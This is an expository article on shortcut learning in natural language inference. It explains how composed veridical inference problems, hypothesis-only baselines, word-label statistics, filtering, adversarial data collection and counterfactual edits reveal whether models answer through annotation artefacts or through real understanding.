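# Shortcut Learning and Genuine Generalisation: Diagnosing Correct Answers Given Without Recognising the Parts

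## Parts, rules and shortcuts: what has to be told apart

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. For the premise "A man tries to catch his dog" and the hypothesis "A man catches his pet", the correct label is neutral, because a man who tries may or may not succeed. A language model that outputs "neutral" may have used the meanings of "tries", "dog" and "pet". It may instead have used a shortcut, a method that has little to do with those meanings and would produce wrong labels on other sentences. Both methods give the same label here, so the answer alone cannot show which one the model used.

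Fu and Frank (2024), in *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI*, built this example from two simpler inferences. The first, which linguists call veridical inference, depends on the verb. If S stands for any sentence, "a man tries to S" leaves open whether S is true, "manages to S" implies that it is true, and "fails to S" implies that it is false. The second is the ordinary inference that if a man catches his dog, he catches his pet. Each part, which Fu and Frank call a "primitive", is also an NLI problem, so a tester can give a model the parts separately as well as the whole.

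### The labels and where they come from

MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, define the labels logically. Entailment means the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction means its negation follows, and neutral covers everything else. Some tests merge contradiction and neutral into a single label, "non-entailment".

But models mostly learned the labels from examples that crowd workers wrote. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) recruited about 2,500 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to write examples for the Stanford corpus, SNLI, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a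 field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The corpus has 570,152 pairs, split almost evenly among the labels.

Photo captions describe concrete scenes and rarely involve belief, time or possibility. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone calls. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs produced by 387 annotators. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so testers can compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text.

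In SNLI, both sentences in a pair are captions for the same photo, so workers could usually assume a single event even though they never saw the photo. This assumption affects the label. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but are neutral otherwise. Two sentences therefore count as a contradiction in SNLI if they cannot both describe the same scene, which is a looser standard than logical contradiction.

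People agreed least on the neutral label. Four more workers relabelled each pair in about a tenth of SNLI, and agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) attributes this to the category itself, which combines pairs on unrelated topics, pairs whose hypothesis adds detail to the premise, and pairs where pragmatics rather than meaning blocks the inference. A model can choose "neutral" for many reasons, and "neutral" is the right label for the man and his dog. The writing task also left habits of phrasing that reveal the labels, which Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) call annotation artefacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*.

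*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects to the NLI task as a whole because it ignores context and what a speaker is trying to do. People who hear "The boy is depressed; the boy is not depressed" look for a reading that makes sense, such as that clinicians disagree, rather than calling it a contradiction. This is a fair complaint against using NLI scores as a general measure of language understanding, but it has less force against a narrower use, where the tester builds the whole from known parts and checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

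### How the parts settle the whole

The composition rule is the function that gives the label of the whole from the labels of the parts. Fu and Frank write it as a table of nine rows, here with illustrations added:

| Row | Verb part | Ordinary part | Whole | As signs | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | entailment | entailment | (+1) × (+1) = +1 | manages to catch his dog → catches his pet |
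| 2 | positive | neutral | neutral | (+1) × 0 = 0 | manages to catch his dog → wears a hat |
| 3 | positive | contradiction | contradiction | (+1) × (−1) = −1 | manages to catch his dog → lets his dog get away |
| 4 | neutral | entailment | neutral | 0 × (+1) = 0 | tries to catch his dog → catches his pet |
| 5 | neutral | neutral | neutral | 0 × 0 = 0 | tries to catch his dog → wears a hat |
| 6 | neutral | contradiction | neutral | 0 × (−1) = 0 | tries to catch his dog → lets his dog get away |
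| 7 | negative | entailment | contradiction | (−1) × (+1) = −1 | fails to catch his dog → catches his pet |
| 8 | negative | neutral | neutral | (−1) × 0 = 0 | fails to catch his dog → wears a hat |
| 9 | negative | contradiction | entailment | (−1) × (−1) = +1 | fails to catch his dog → lets his dog get away |

The fifth column shows that the rule is multiplication of signs. Let *v* be +1 if the verb makes S true, 0 if it leaves S open and −1 if it makes S false. Let *n* be +1 if S entails the hypothesis, 0 if S leaves it open and −1 if S contradicts it. The label of the whole is *v* × *n*. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui, 2021) has an earlier version with two labels and four rows. Its rule is also a product, with entailment as 1 and non-entailment as 0. Yanaka et al. note that without a rule like this, a model would have to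 memorise an exponential number of combinations.

When the verb is "tries", the label is neutral whatever the ordinary part is. In all, five of the nine rows are neutral. Fu and Frank combined 21 verbs with 2,130 sentence pairs to make 44,730 composed problems. Of these, 26,049 are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would be right 58% of the time.

The rule is a labelling convention, and it departs from strict logic in the rows with "fails". A man who fails to catch his dog may still catch his cat, so row 7 should strictly be neutral. MacCartney and Manning's table for chaining such relations gives the same result, since a negation followed by a one-way entailment yields a relation that they class with neutral. Row 7 is strictly correct only where S and the hypothesis mean the same, and row 9 only where they are exact opposites, one of which must be true. Row 8 can also be wrong. "A man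 catches an animal" leaves open whether he catches a dog, but a man who fails to catch any animal has not caught a dog. Row 7 is still defensible if both sentences describe one scene with one animal in it, as in SNLI.

The rule has a different problem with "tries", because it covers only what follows from S, and some conclusions follow from the attempt itself. "A man tries to catch his dog" entails "A man has a dog", but under row 4 the label would be neutral. Anyone who generates test items from the table needs to check for such cases. The example of the man and his pet is unaffected, because the rule and logic both give neutral.

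Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, collected human judgements on about 1,500 sentences with 137 verb constructions and found that people tend to take the embedded sentence as true, even after verbs that should leave it open. Told that most visitors "prefer to linger in Formentera", raters tended to conclude that most visitors do linger there. The class that linguists assign to a verb explained only about 11% of the variation in the ratings. When two annotators checked 200 of Fu and Frank's items, they departed from the intended verb label in 15 cases, and 87% of those fitted the same bias. The labels are usable because these cases are a small share of the items, but a model that reads "tries to S" as implying S makes a mistake that people also make.

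### What makes a route a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. It classifies decision rules by the data they work on. An overfitted rule works only on the training data. A shortcut also works on new data from the same source, which is what benchmarks usually test, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended solution would still work.

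In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around, because the network had learned location. Shape would have worked equally well on the training set, as would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended cue.

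What counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the tester intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that people usually can't write down the intended solution to a complex problem. Composed NLI problems are an exception. The nine rows state the intended solution in full, including its flaws, so a tester can work out in advance where a given shortcut will agree with it.

One candidate shortcut is word overlap, which means answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Yanaka and colleagues give the premise "Jo knows that Ann or Bob left", which contains every word of "Bob left" but does not entail it. Another candidate uses the verb alone. Fu and Frank (2023) noticed in *SETI*, an earlier benchmark with two labels, that a model could answer "non-entailment" after every verb like "hopes" and ignore the rest of the sentence. By the rule, this shortcut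 is never wrong, because zero times anything is zero, and a careful reasoner could stop at the verb too. A correct answer after "hopes" or "tries" is therefore no evidence that the model recognised the rest of the sentence.

Adapting a maxim from animal psychology, Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result, though they add that neural networks may well have such abilities. A shortcut could produce a correct "neutral" answer, but the answer is not evidence that the model used one.

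### Three claims behind one correct answer

A model can answer a composed problem correctly even if it did not recognise the parts, did not combine them by the rule, or would not do both for combinations it has not met. In the example of the man and his dog, the model could correctly answer "neutral" in any of these cases.

Suppose a model multiplies correctly but labels the parts wrongly. It treats "tries to S" as making S true, and it treats catching a dog as leaving open whether one catches a pet. It then computes (+1) × 0 = 0 and gives the right answer, "neutral", with both labels wrong. Five of the nine possible pairs of labels multiply to zero, so a model that guessed both labels at random and then applied the rule would get the whole right five times in nine. In four of those five cases, at least one label would be wrong.

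A model that labels both parts correctly may still combine the labels using a function other than the product. It could answer with the verb's label alone, which gives "neutral" here and matches the table in rows 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A closer approximation answers "neutral" if either part is neutral, otherwise "contradiction" if either part is negative, and otherwise "entailment". This function matches the product in every row except row 9, where two negatives should cancel, so a test set without row 9 will never expose it, however large the set is.

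The claim about new combinations can fail even when a model has the parts right and gives the right whole for every pairing in its training data, because it may have stored the answers pairing by pairing. If the training data often put "tries" in front of an entailment like the one from dog to pet, the stored answer, "neutral", is correct, but the model has nothing stored for a pairing it never saw. Fu and Frank test for this with held-out combinations. Their training data can include "tries to do a stunt" and "fails to catch his dog", while the test uses "tries to catch his dog", which pairs an open verb with an entailment, a combination missing from the training data.

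*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley to grade how new a test sentence is compared with the training data. At the weak end, familiar words occur in new combinations, each in a grammatical position it held in training. At the strong end, words occur in positions they never held in training. If a model has been trained on "tries to do a stunt" and "fails to catch his dog", then "tries to catch his dog" belongs at the weak end, so success on it supports a fairly modest claim.

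To show that a model recognises the parts, a tester has to ask about each part separately and compare those answers with the answer to the whole for each item. Correct answers on the parts show that the model can recognise them, but not that it used them to reach the whole. Evidence for the rule has to come from items on which rival functions give different labels, especially row 9, and from changes to a single part. Replacing "tries" with "manages", for example, should change the answer from neutral to entailment. To support the claim about new combinations, the tester needs items whose parts occurred in training but whose pairing did not, and has to state how new the pairing is. Vegner and colleagues argue that behaviour supports conclusions about a model's internal representations only if the task requires the ability in question. Because this is very difficult to demonstrate, they want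 researchers to examine the representations directly as well.

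## Checking whether a dataset gives the answer away

A tester can look for shortcuts in a dataset before testing any model on it. An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should carry little information about the label. For example, "A man catches his pet" can be entailed by one premise, neutral given another and contradicted by a third. If a classifier given only the hypotheses predicts the labels much better than chance, the hypotheses themselves contain clues to the labels.

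Such a classifier is a hypothesis-only baseline. It belongs to a wider family, partial-input baselines, for which Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure. The tester

1. chooses which part of the input to keep,
2. cuts every training and test example down to that part,
3. trains a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training examples, and
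4. measures its accuracy on the reduced test examples.

The tester then compares this accuracy with the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Training from scratch matters because unfamiliar input alone may make a model trained on full pairs do badly on half a pair, and that failure would not be evidence about the dataset. As Feng and colleagues point out, reading through the examples is no substitute because people judge items one at a time. Someone reading the hypothesis "Nobody is outside" would see no problem without counting how often "nobody" occurs with each label.

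### The 2018 audit of SNLI and MultiNLI

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that represents a sentence by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test hypotheses correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% for genres that also occur in the training data (the "matched" test set), against a baseline of 35.4%, and 52.3% for other genres, against 35.2%. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

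A classifier gets some items right by luck, so these scores don't directly measure how many items contain a give-away. Suppose give-aways let it label some items correctly, and it guessed evenly among three labels on the rest. It would need give-aways in about half of SNLI to score 67.0%, and in about three in ten items of matched MultiNLI to reach its score there.

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training set:

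PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Here p(word, label) is the share of all counts that belong to that word with that label, while p(word) and p(label) are the overall shares of the word and of the label. If the word and label were unrelated, p(word, label) would equal p(word) × p(label), and the PMI would be 0. A positive PMI means that the word occurs with the label more often than it would if the two were unrelated.

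Rare words distort this measure, because a word that occurs three times can easily occur with the same label each time by chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore smoothed the raw counts by adding 100 to each. The table below shows the effect on invented counts for a training set with only three different words.

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Counts after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
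| nobody | 0 | 0 | 300 | 100, 100, 400 |
| unicycle | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100, 100, 103 |
| man | 1,000 | 1,000 | 697 | 1,100, 1,100, 797 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,300, 1,300, 1,300 |

Without smoothing, "nobody" accounts for 300 of the 3,000 counts, all in contradictions. Contradictions make up a third of the total, so the PMI of "nobody" is log [0.1 / (0.1 × 1/3)] = log 3, or about 1.10 in natural logarithms. But "unicycle" also gets log 3, although it occurs only three times. After smoothing, the counts total 3,900, and the PMI of "nobody" is log [(400/3,900) / ((600/3,900) × 1/3)] = log 2, or about 0.69. The PMI of "unicycle" falls to log 1.02, or about 0.02, so the rare word drops out of the ranking.

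In the real data, the strongest cues for contradiction were negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". "Sleeping" was another, because a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes, and so was "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to add plausible details that the caption left out, using modifiers ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("favorite") or a purpose. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was selling them "to help provide for her family". Entailed hypotheses were vaguer than their premises, with "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar, "outdoors" for a beach, and "some" or "at least" for an exact number.

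SNLI's instructions gave every worker an example about two dogs in a field, and several of these habits appear in its wording: "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example primed the workers. This was a conjecture, because they had no comparison group with different instructions. However, language models that later received the same instructions also picked up words from the example.

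The classifier did well by adding up many small cues, and no single word accounts for much of its score. Of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI, none occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found cues longer than a word by searching for phrases with gaps. In their count, 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions, and 95.9% of those with the pattern "A … … outdoors." were entailments.

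Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Workers may have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI, perhaps because its genres vary more.

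### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues also used the baseline to divide each test set, calling an item easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone and hard otherwise. They then trained three of the best NLI models of the time on full premise-hypothesis pairs and scored them on each subset. The strongest, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), got 86.5% of the SNLI test set right, with 93.4% on easy items and 72.7% on hard ones. On matched MultiNLI it got 77.0% overall, with 87.6% on easy items and 64.1% on hard ones.

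Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models owed most of their success to the easy items and relied heavily on artefacts. Their results support a weaker conclusion. Easy items make up 67% of the SNLI test set, so they would supply most of the correct answers for almost any model, and they supplied about 72% of DIIN's. fastText gets every hard item wrong by construction, so a model that simply copied its answers would have scored zero on those items, whereas DIIN scored 72.7%. The 20-point gap between easy and hard items is consistent with a model that relies on the cues, but easy items may also be easier for other reasons. For example, a hurried worker might write a blunt contradiction and phrase it in a stock way. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which applies partial-input audits to the task of locating errors in the work of AI agents, notes that a successful baseline shows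 that a cue exists, not that models use it.

Later models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Liu and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, which scored 91.7% on the whole SNLI test set and 82.7% on Gururangan and colleagues' hard items. They also built a stricter hard set, containing only items in which every known phrase pattern points to a wrong label. One of its hypotheses is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The premise entails it, but "no" usually signals contradiction and "his way" usually signals neutral. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on this set and 98.9% on items whose patterns all point to the right label. The stricter set is more informative because its cues are misleading, whereas an item can be in the original hard set just because it had no useful cues and fastText misclassified it.

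### The same audit on ten datasets

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in both SNLI and MultiNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) asked whether datasets built in other ways avoid the problem. They audited those two, datasets in which people only judged existing pairs, and datasets that researchers converted automatically from other language tasks.

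| Dataset | Origin of the items | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Majority rate (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote hypotheses | 69.0 | 34.3 | +34.7 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | people wrote hypotheses | 55.5 | 35.5 | +20.1 |
| SciTail | people judged pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 | +6.5 |
| JOCI | people judged pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 | +5.4 |
| Add-one RTE | people judged pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
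| SICK | people judged pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | people judged pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
| SPR | automatic conversion | 86.6 | 65.4 | +21.1 |
| FN+ | automatic conversion | 61.1 | 57.5 | +3.6 |
| DPR | automatic conversion | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The baseline beat the majority rate on six of the ten datasets. On SPR it also beat 80.6%, the best published result for models that were given the premise too. Human writing is therefore not the only source of cues, though the gain was by far the largest on SNLI.

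The cues also differ in kind. Poliak and colleagues looked for single-word give-aways with a simpler measure than PMI, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label. In SNLI, 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping" carry the label contradiction, and 87% of those of "tries" carry the label neutral. FN+ has few such words. Its builders made hypotheses by swapping one word of the premise for another, and bad swaps produced ungrammatical sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the baseline had correctly classed as entailed and found that 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 they checked that it had correctly classed as not entailed.

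In SPR, by contrast, many hypotheses have the form "X was sentient", and the baseline correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Accurate knowledge about the world is enough to judge these items, so they do not test inference from the premise. A tester who wants to know whether a model combined two sentences has to set them aside.

### Datasets that language models write

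Researchers now often have a language model write the hypotheses, which is cheaper than hiring people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, rebuilt part of SNLI this way. They gave three models released in 2023 (GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b) a third of SNLI's training premises and the instructions written for its crowd workers. For each version, they trained a hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. The classifiers scored 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

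The models' vocabulary was much more repetitive. A simple classifier restricted to the ten most informative words scored over 60% on each model-written set, but barely passed the majority rate on SNLI. The first version of *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) reported that "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, which is more than one in five of the about 44,500 in the training set. Some give-aways came straight from the instructions, which included the sentence "There are animals outdoors". Of Mistral's hypotheses containing "there", 99% were labelled entailment.

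When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. So a dataset can have accurate labels even when most of them can be predicted from the hypotheses alone. GPT-4's hypotheses also had patterns similar to the crowd workers', since a classifier trained on SNLI's human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI itself.

Two datasets from 2026 suggest that explicit instructions help keep giveaway cues out. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 write hypotheses in two styles. One followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and the other followed rules against the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. A classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses got 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style items right, more than the 54.3% it got on MultiNLI itself, but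 only 41.9% of the items written under the rules. As there are 148 of these items, that is about 13 more correct answers than the one third expected from guessing. However, the classifier can only detect cues that also appear in MultiNLI, so it would miss a new one, such as GPT-4's habit of mentioning swimming pools.

Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, used GPT-5.2 to write 2,160 items about the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries. Their instructions banned simple negation in contradictions, hedges such as "might" in neutral hypotheses, and differences of more than four words between the hypotheses for one premise. To test the dataset, they prompted two existing Gemma models without the premise and report scores of 21–29% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Random guessing would give about 33%, so they take these scores as evidence that the dataset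 is robust. But neither model had trained on SEA-NLI's hypotheses, so they had no chance to learn which phrasings go with which labels. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about artefacts, and the usual audit, which trains a model on the hypotheses alone, remains to be done.

### Why a failed baseline does not prove a clean dataset

Even a properly trained baseline can miss a shortcut if it sees only the premise or only the hypothesis. Feng and colleagues showed this with altered copies of SNLI. In one, they added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. When the premise had code word A, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. Other premise code words changed which labels B, D and F meant, so each code word alone occurred equally often with all three labels. A classifier that sees both sentences can use the code words to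 get every label right without understanding the text, but the code words don't help a classifier that sees only one sentence.

Composed NLI problems have a similar structure. Suppose the nine rows of the composition table are equally common, so that always answering "neutral" is right in five of them, or 56%. A classifier that uses only the verb's label also gets five right, with all three rows for "tries" and one of three for each of the other verbs. A classifier that uses only the ordinary part gets the same score. Both partial-input baselines would therefore stay at the majority rate, while the faulty rule that goes wrong only when two negatives should cancel would score eight out of nine, or 89%. The baselines can't detect this fault because each uses only one part, and the fault is in how the two parts are combined.

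Feng and colleagues also found such a shortcut in the real SNLI. Their BERT classifier got 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise. With that noun, it solved 15% of the items that had counted as hard. In one of them, the premise is about a boy smiling at a camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". Given only "camera" and the hypothesis, the classifier correctly chose contradiction. The most similar training examples also had premises about children smiling at cameras and hypotheses that said they were crying. Feng and colleagues regard the added noun as useless to a human reader. That may be too strong here, because people tend to smile at cameras, but SNLI was certainly not designed to test that inference.

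A baseline may also fail because it is weak. In Poliak and colleagues' audit, the classifier gave every SICK item the majority label, so the audit found no sign that the hypotheses gave the labels away. But Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI, applied it to SICK and got an AUC of 0.625. AUC measures how well a model ranks items by label, with 0.5 for chance. SICK's hypotheses evidently carry some information about their labels, but accuracy was too insensitive to detect it when one label was so common.

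A model can also answer correctly without using the supplied evidence if it already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis examined yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence passages. A classifier trained on the questions alone scored 64.5%, just under the 64.9% obtained by always giving the more common answer, so the wording contains no detectable give-away. Language models nevertheless kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance when the passages were missing, most likely because they already knew the biology. A correct answer to one of these questions therefore does not show that a model used the evidence.

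### Filtering, balancing and adversarial writing

Gururangan and colleagues warned against expecting too much from the obvious remedy of deleting the items that the baseline solves. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels instead. Deletion also removes legitimate inferences. "Animal" is a cue for entailment in SNLI partly because dogs are animals, and a model needs to learn that. Each such item is correct on its own, and the only fault is how often the word occurs with each label.

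In SEA-NLI, hypothesis length predicted the label better after items were rewritten to remove shortcuts. Chomphooyod and colleagues rejected items that either a word-based classifier or a strong NLI model got right, and had GPT-5.2 rewrite them until both failed. They then tested a crude rule that ranks hypotheses by length and labels the longest as entailments and the shortest as neutral. The rule's F1 was 51% on the unfiltered data, 39% on the items that passed the filter without rewriting, and 54% on the rewritten "hard" items. They attribute the rise to a surplus of entailments in the hard set.

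The dataset SWAG asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Its builders chose the wrong answers to defeat a group of simple classifiers, including some that saw only part of the input. BERT, given the full input, then solved it easily. Feng and colleagues think this kind of filtering may leave a dataset just difficult enough to defeat the filter.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of filtering the training data on an NLI model called ESIM. They removed every SNLI training item with a phrase pattern that predicted its label more than 80% of the time, which left 67% of the data. Zhang and colleagues used a model called DIIN and kept all the items, but weighted each one by the inverse of the estimated probability of its label given its hypothesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, 5 are neutral and 5 are entailments. Each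 contradiction gets a weight of 1/0.9, and each of the others gets 1/0.05, or 20. Each label then has a total weight of 100, so "nobody" no longer predicts the label. Estimates near zero are unreliable, and small errors in them produce huge weights, so Zhang and colleagues added a smoothing term.

| Model and training on SNLI | Whole test set (%) | Easy items (%) | Hard items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
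| ESIM, all data (Liu and colleagues) | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 |
| ESIM, filtered | 86.2 | 92.1 | 70.9 |
| DIIN, equal weights (Zhang and colleagues) | 87.0 | 93.5 | 73.8 |
| DIIN, balanced weights | 78.9 | 80.7 | 75.4 |

The two studies define easy and hard differently, so results can only be compared within each study. In both, the gap shrank mostly because the model got worse on easy items, while accuracy on hard items rose by two or three points. When Liu and colleagues filtered more strictly, removing items with patterns above 50%, only 4% of the training data remained and accuracy on hard items fell to 53.8%.

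The case for balancing is stronger when the test data come from a different dataset. MultiNLI's cues are misleading on JOCI, one of the datasets in which people only judged pairs, and balanced weights raised the accuracy of a MultiNLI-trained DIIN there from 41.2% to 48.6%. SNLI's cues are roughly neutral on JOCI, and balancing improved an SNLI-trained model by less than one point. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) studies a similar remedy, which also starts by training a hypothesis-only model.

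Adversarial writing replaces a dataset instead of repairing it. To build *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a trained model would get wrong. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. When the model erred, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger model on the new data and began another round.

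They did this in three rounds, against BERT in the first and groups of RoBERTa models in the other two. The passages came from Wikipedia at first, with news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides added in the third round. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18% in the first round to 8–9% in the others. The resulting dataset has 162,865 training items and 3,200 test items. The test sets contain only confirmed errors, and part of them comes from writers with no work in the training data, so a model can't rely on knowing a writer's style there. RoBERTa, trained on all the rounds plus older datasets, scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three test sets.

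This method has an advantage over filtering with a hypothesis-only baseline: the opposing model receives both sentences, so the writers can also defeat shortcuts that depend on the pair. But it takes far more labour and favours items that were difficult for BERT and RoBERTa. Some hypothesis cues also remained. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple word-based classifier on ANLI's hypotheses and got 42.0–43.1% on the three test sets, where chance is one third. The same kind of classifier got 54.3% on MultiNLI, so ANLI's margin over chance is a little under half as large. They note that a stronger classifier would probably find more cues.

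## Testing whether a model relies on those cues

A successful hypothesis-only baseline shows that a dataset contains cues, but a model trained on whole pairs may still have learned to use the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare this to teaching a person from examples that make cheating possible. A person who sees only part of each example has to cheat, but may learn to do the task properly if shown all of it.

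One test of what RoBERTa had learned from SNLI used test items edited by hand. The items were ones that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly. Each edit kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise put the girl in a green field, so the pair was a contradiction. The new premise put her on an ox in the Sahara, which made the pair an entailment. Any cue in the hypothesis still pointed to contradiction, so a model that ignored the premise would get the edited item wrong.

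RoBERTa labelled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items correctly, compared with 91% of the ordinary test set. A word-based classifier that saw both sentences labelled only 16% of the edited items correctly. RoBERTa was therefore using the premise, but not equally well for every kind of edit. Its accuracy was 76–90% for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. RoBERTa may have kept treating an added detail in the hypothesis as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise supplied that detail. The "they don't" in the title is too strong for these figures. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude more carefully that a strong baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise, but doesn't prove that it is.

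In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) used a cruder edit that a program can make, replacing each premise with one from another item chosen at random. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". Twelve models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answer only 47–82% of the time, while models fine-tuned on RTE, an older NLI dataset with weaker cues, changed theirs 97–100% of the time. GPT-3's results show why accuracy alone can mislead. With nine MultiNLI examples in its prompt instead of none, its accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but it changed its answer for only 62% of the swapped premises, down from 93%.

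The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Srikanth and Rudinger used new premises that determine whether the hypothesis is true, while Elazar and colleagues used random premises that have no bearing on it. A model could use the premise when it is relevant and rely on the hypothesis alone when it isn't. The studies also used different datasets. Elazar and colleagues excluded SNLI because "neutral" was right for only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked, as two captions about a man often seem to describe the same man. They also point out that a model relying on word overlap would pass their test, since random sentences share few words.

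Whether a model relies on a cue can also depend on its training. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao gave models logs of an AI agent's work and asked which step contained the error. In 310 of 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. Two small open models fine-tuned on such logs found the error at least 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, without this training, found it 58.8% of the time. When Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models lost 31–99 points, which shows that they had depended on where the reasoning stopped. The models without fine-tuning had seen the same cue but did not depend on it, and they lost at most 9 points.

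### Deleting and shuffling words

Another way to test whether a model relies on cues is to damage the text. Researchers delete every noun or verb, keep only certain kinds of words, shuffle the word order or remove the premise, and then measure how accurate the model still is. If people can no longer label the damaged pairs but the model can, it may be using something other than the meaning of the text.

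Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, did this with a BERT model fine-tuned on ordinary MultiNLI items.

| Change to the test items | BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7 |
| No determiners ("the", "every") | 79.3 |
| No verbs | 74.0 |
| No adverbs | 72.4 |
| No nouns | 69.8 |
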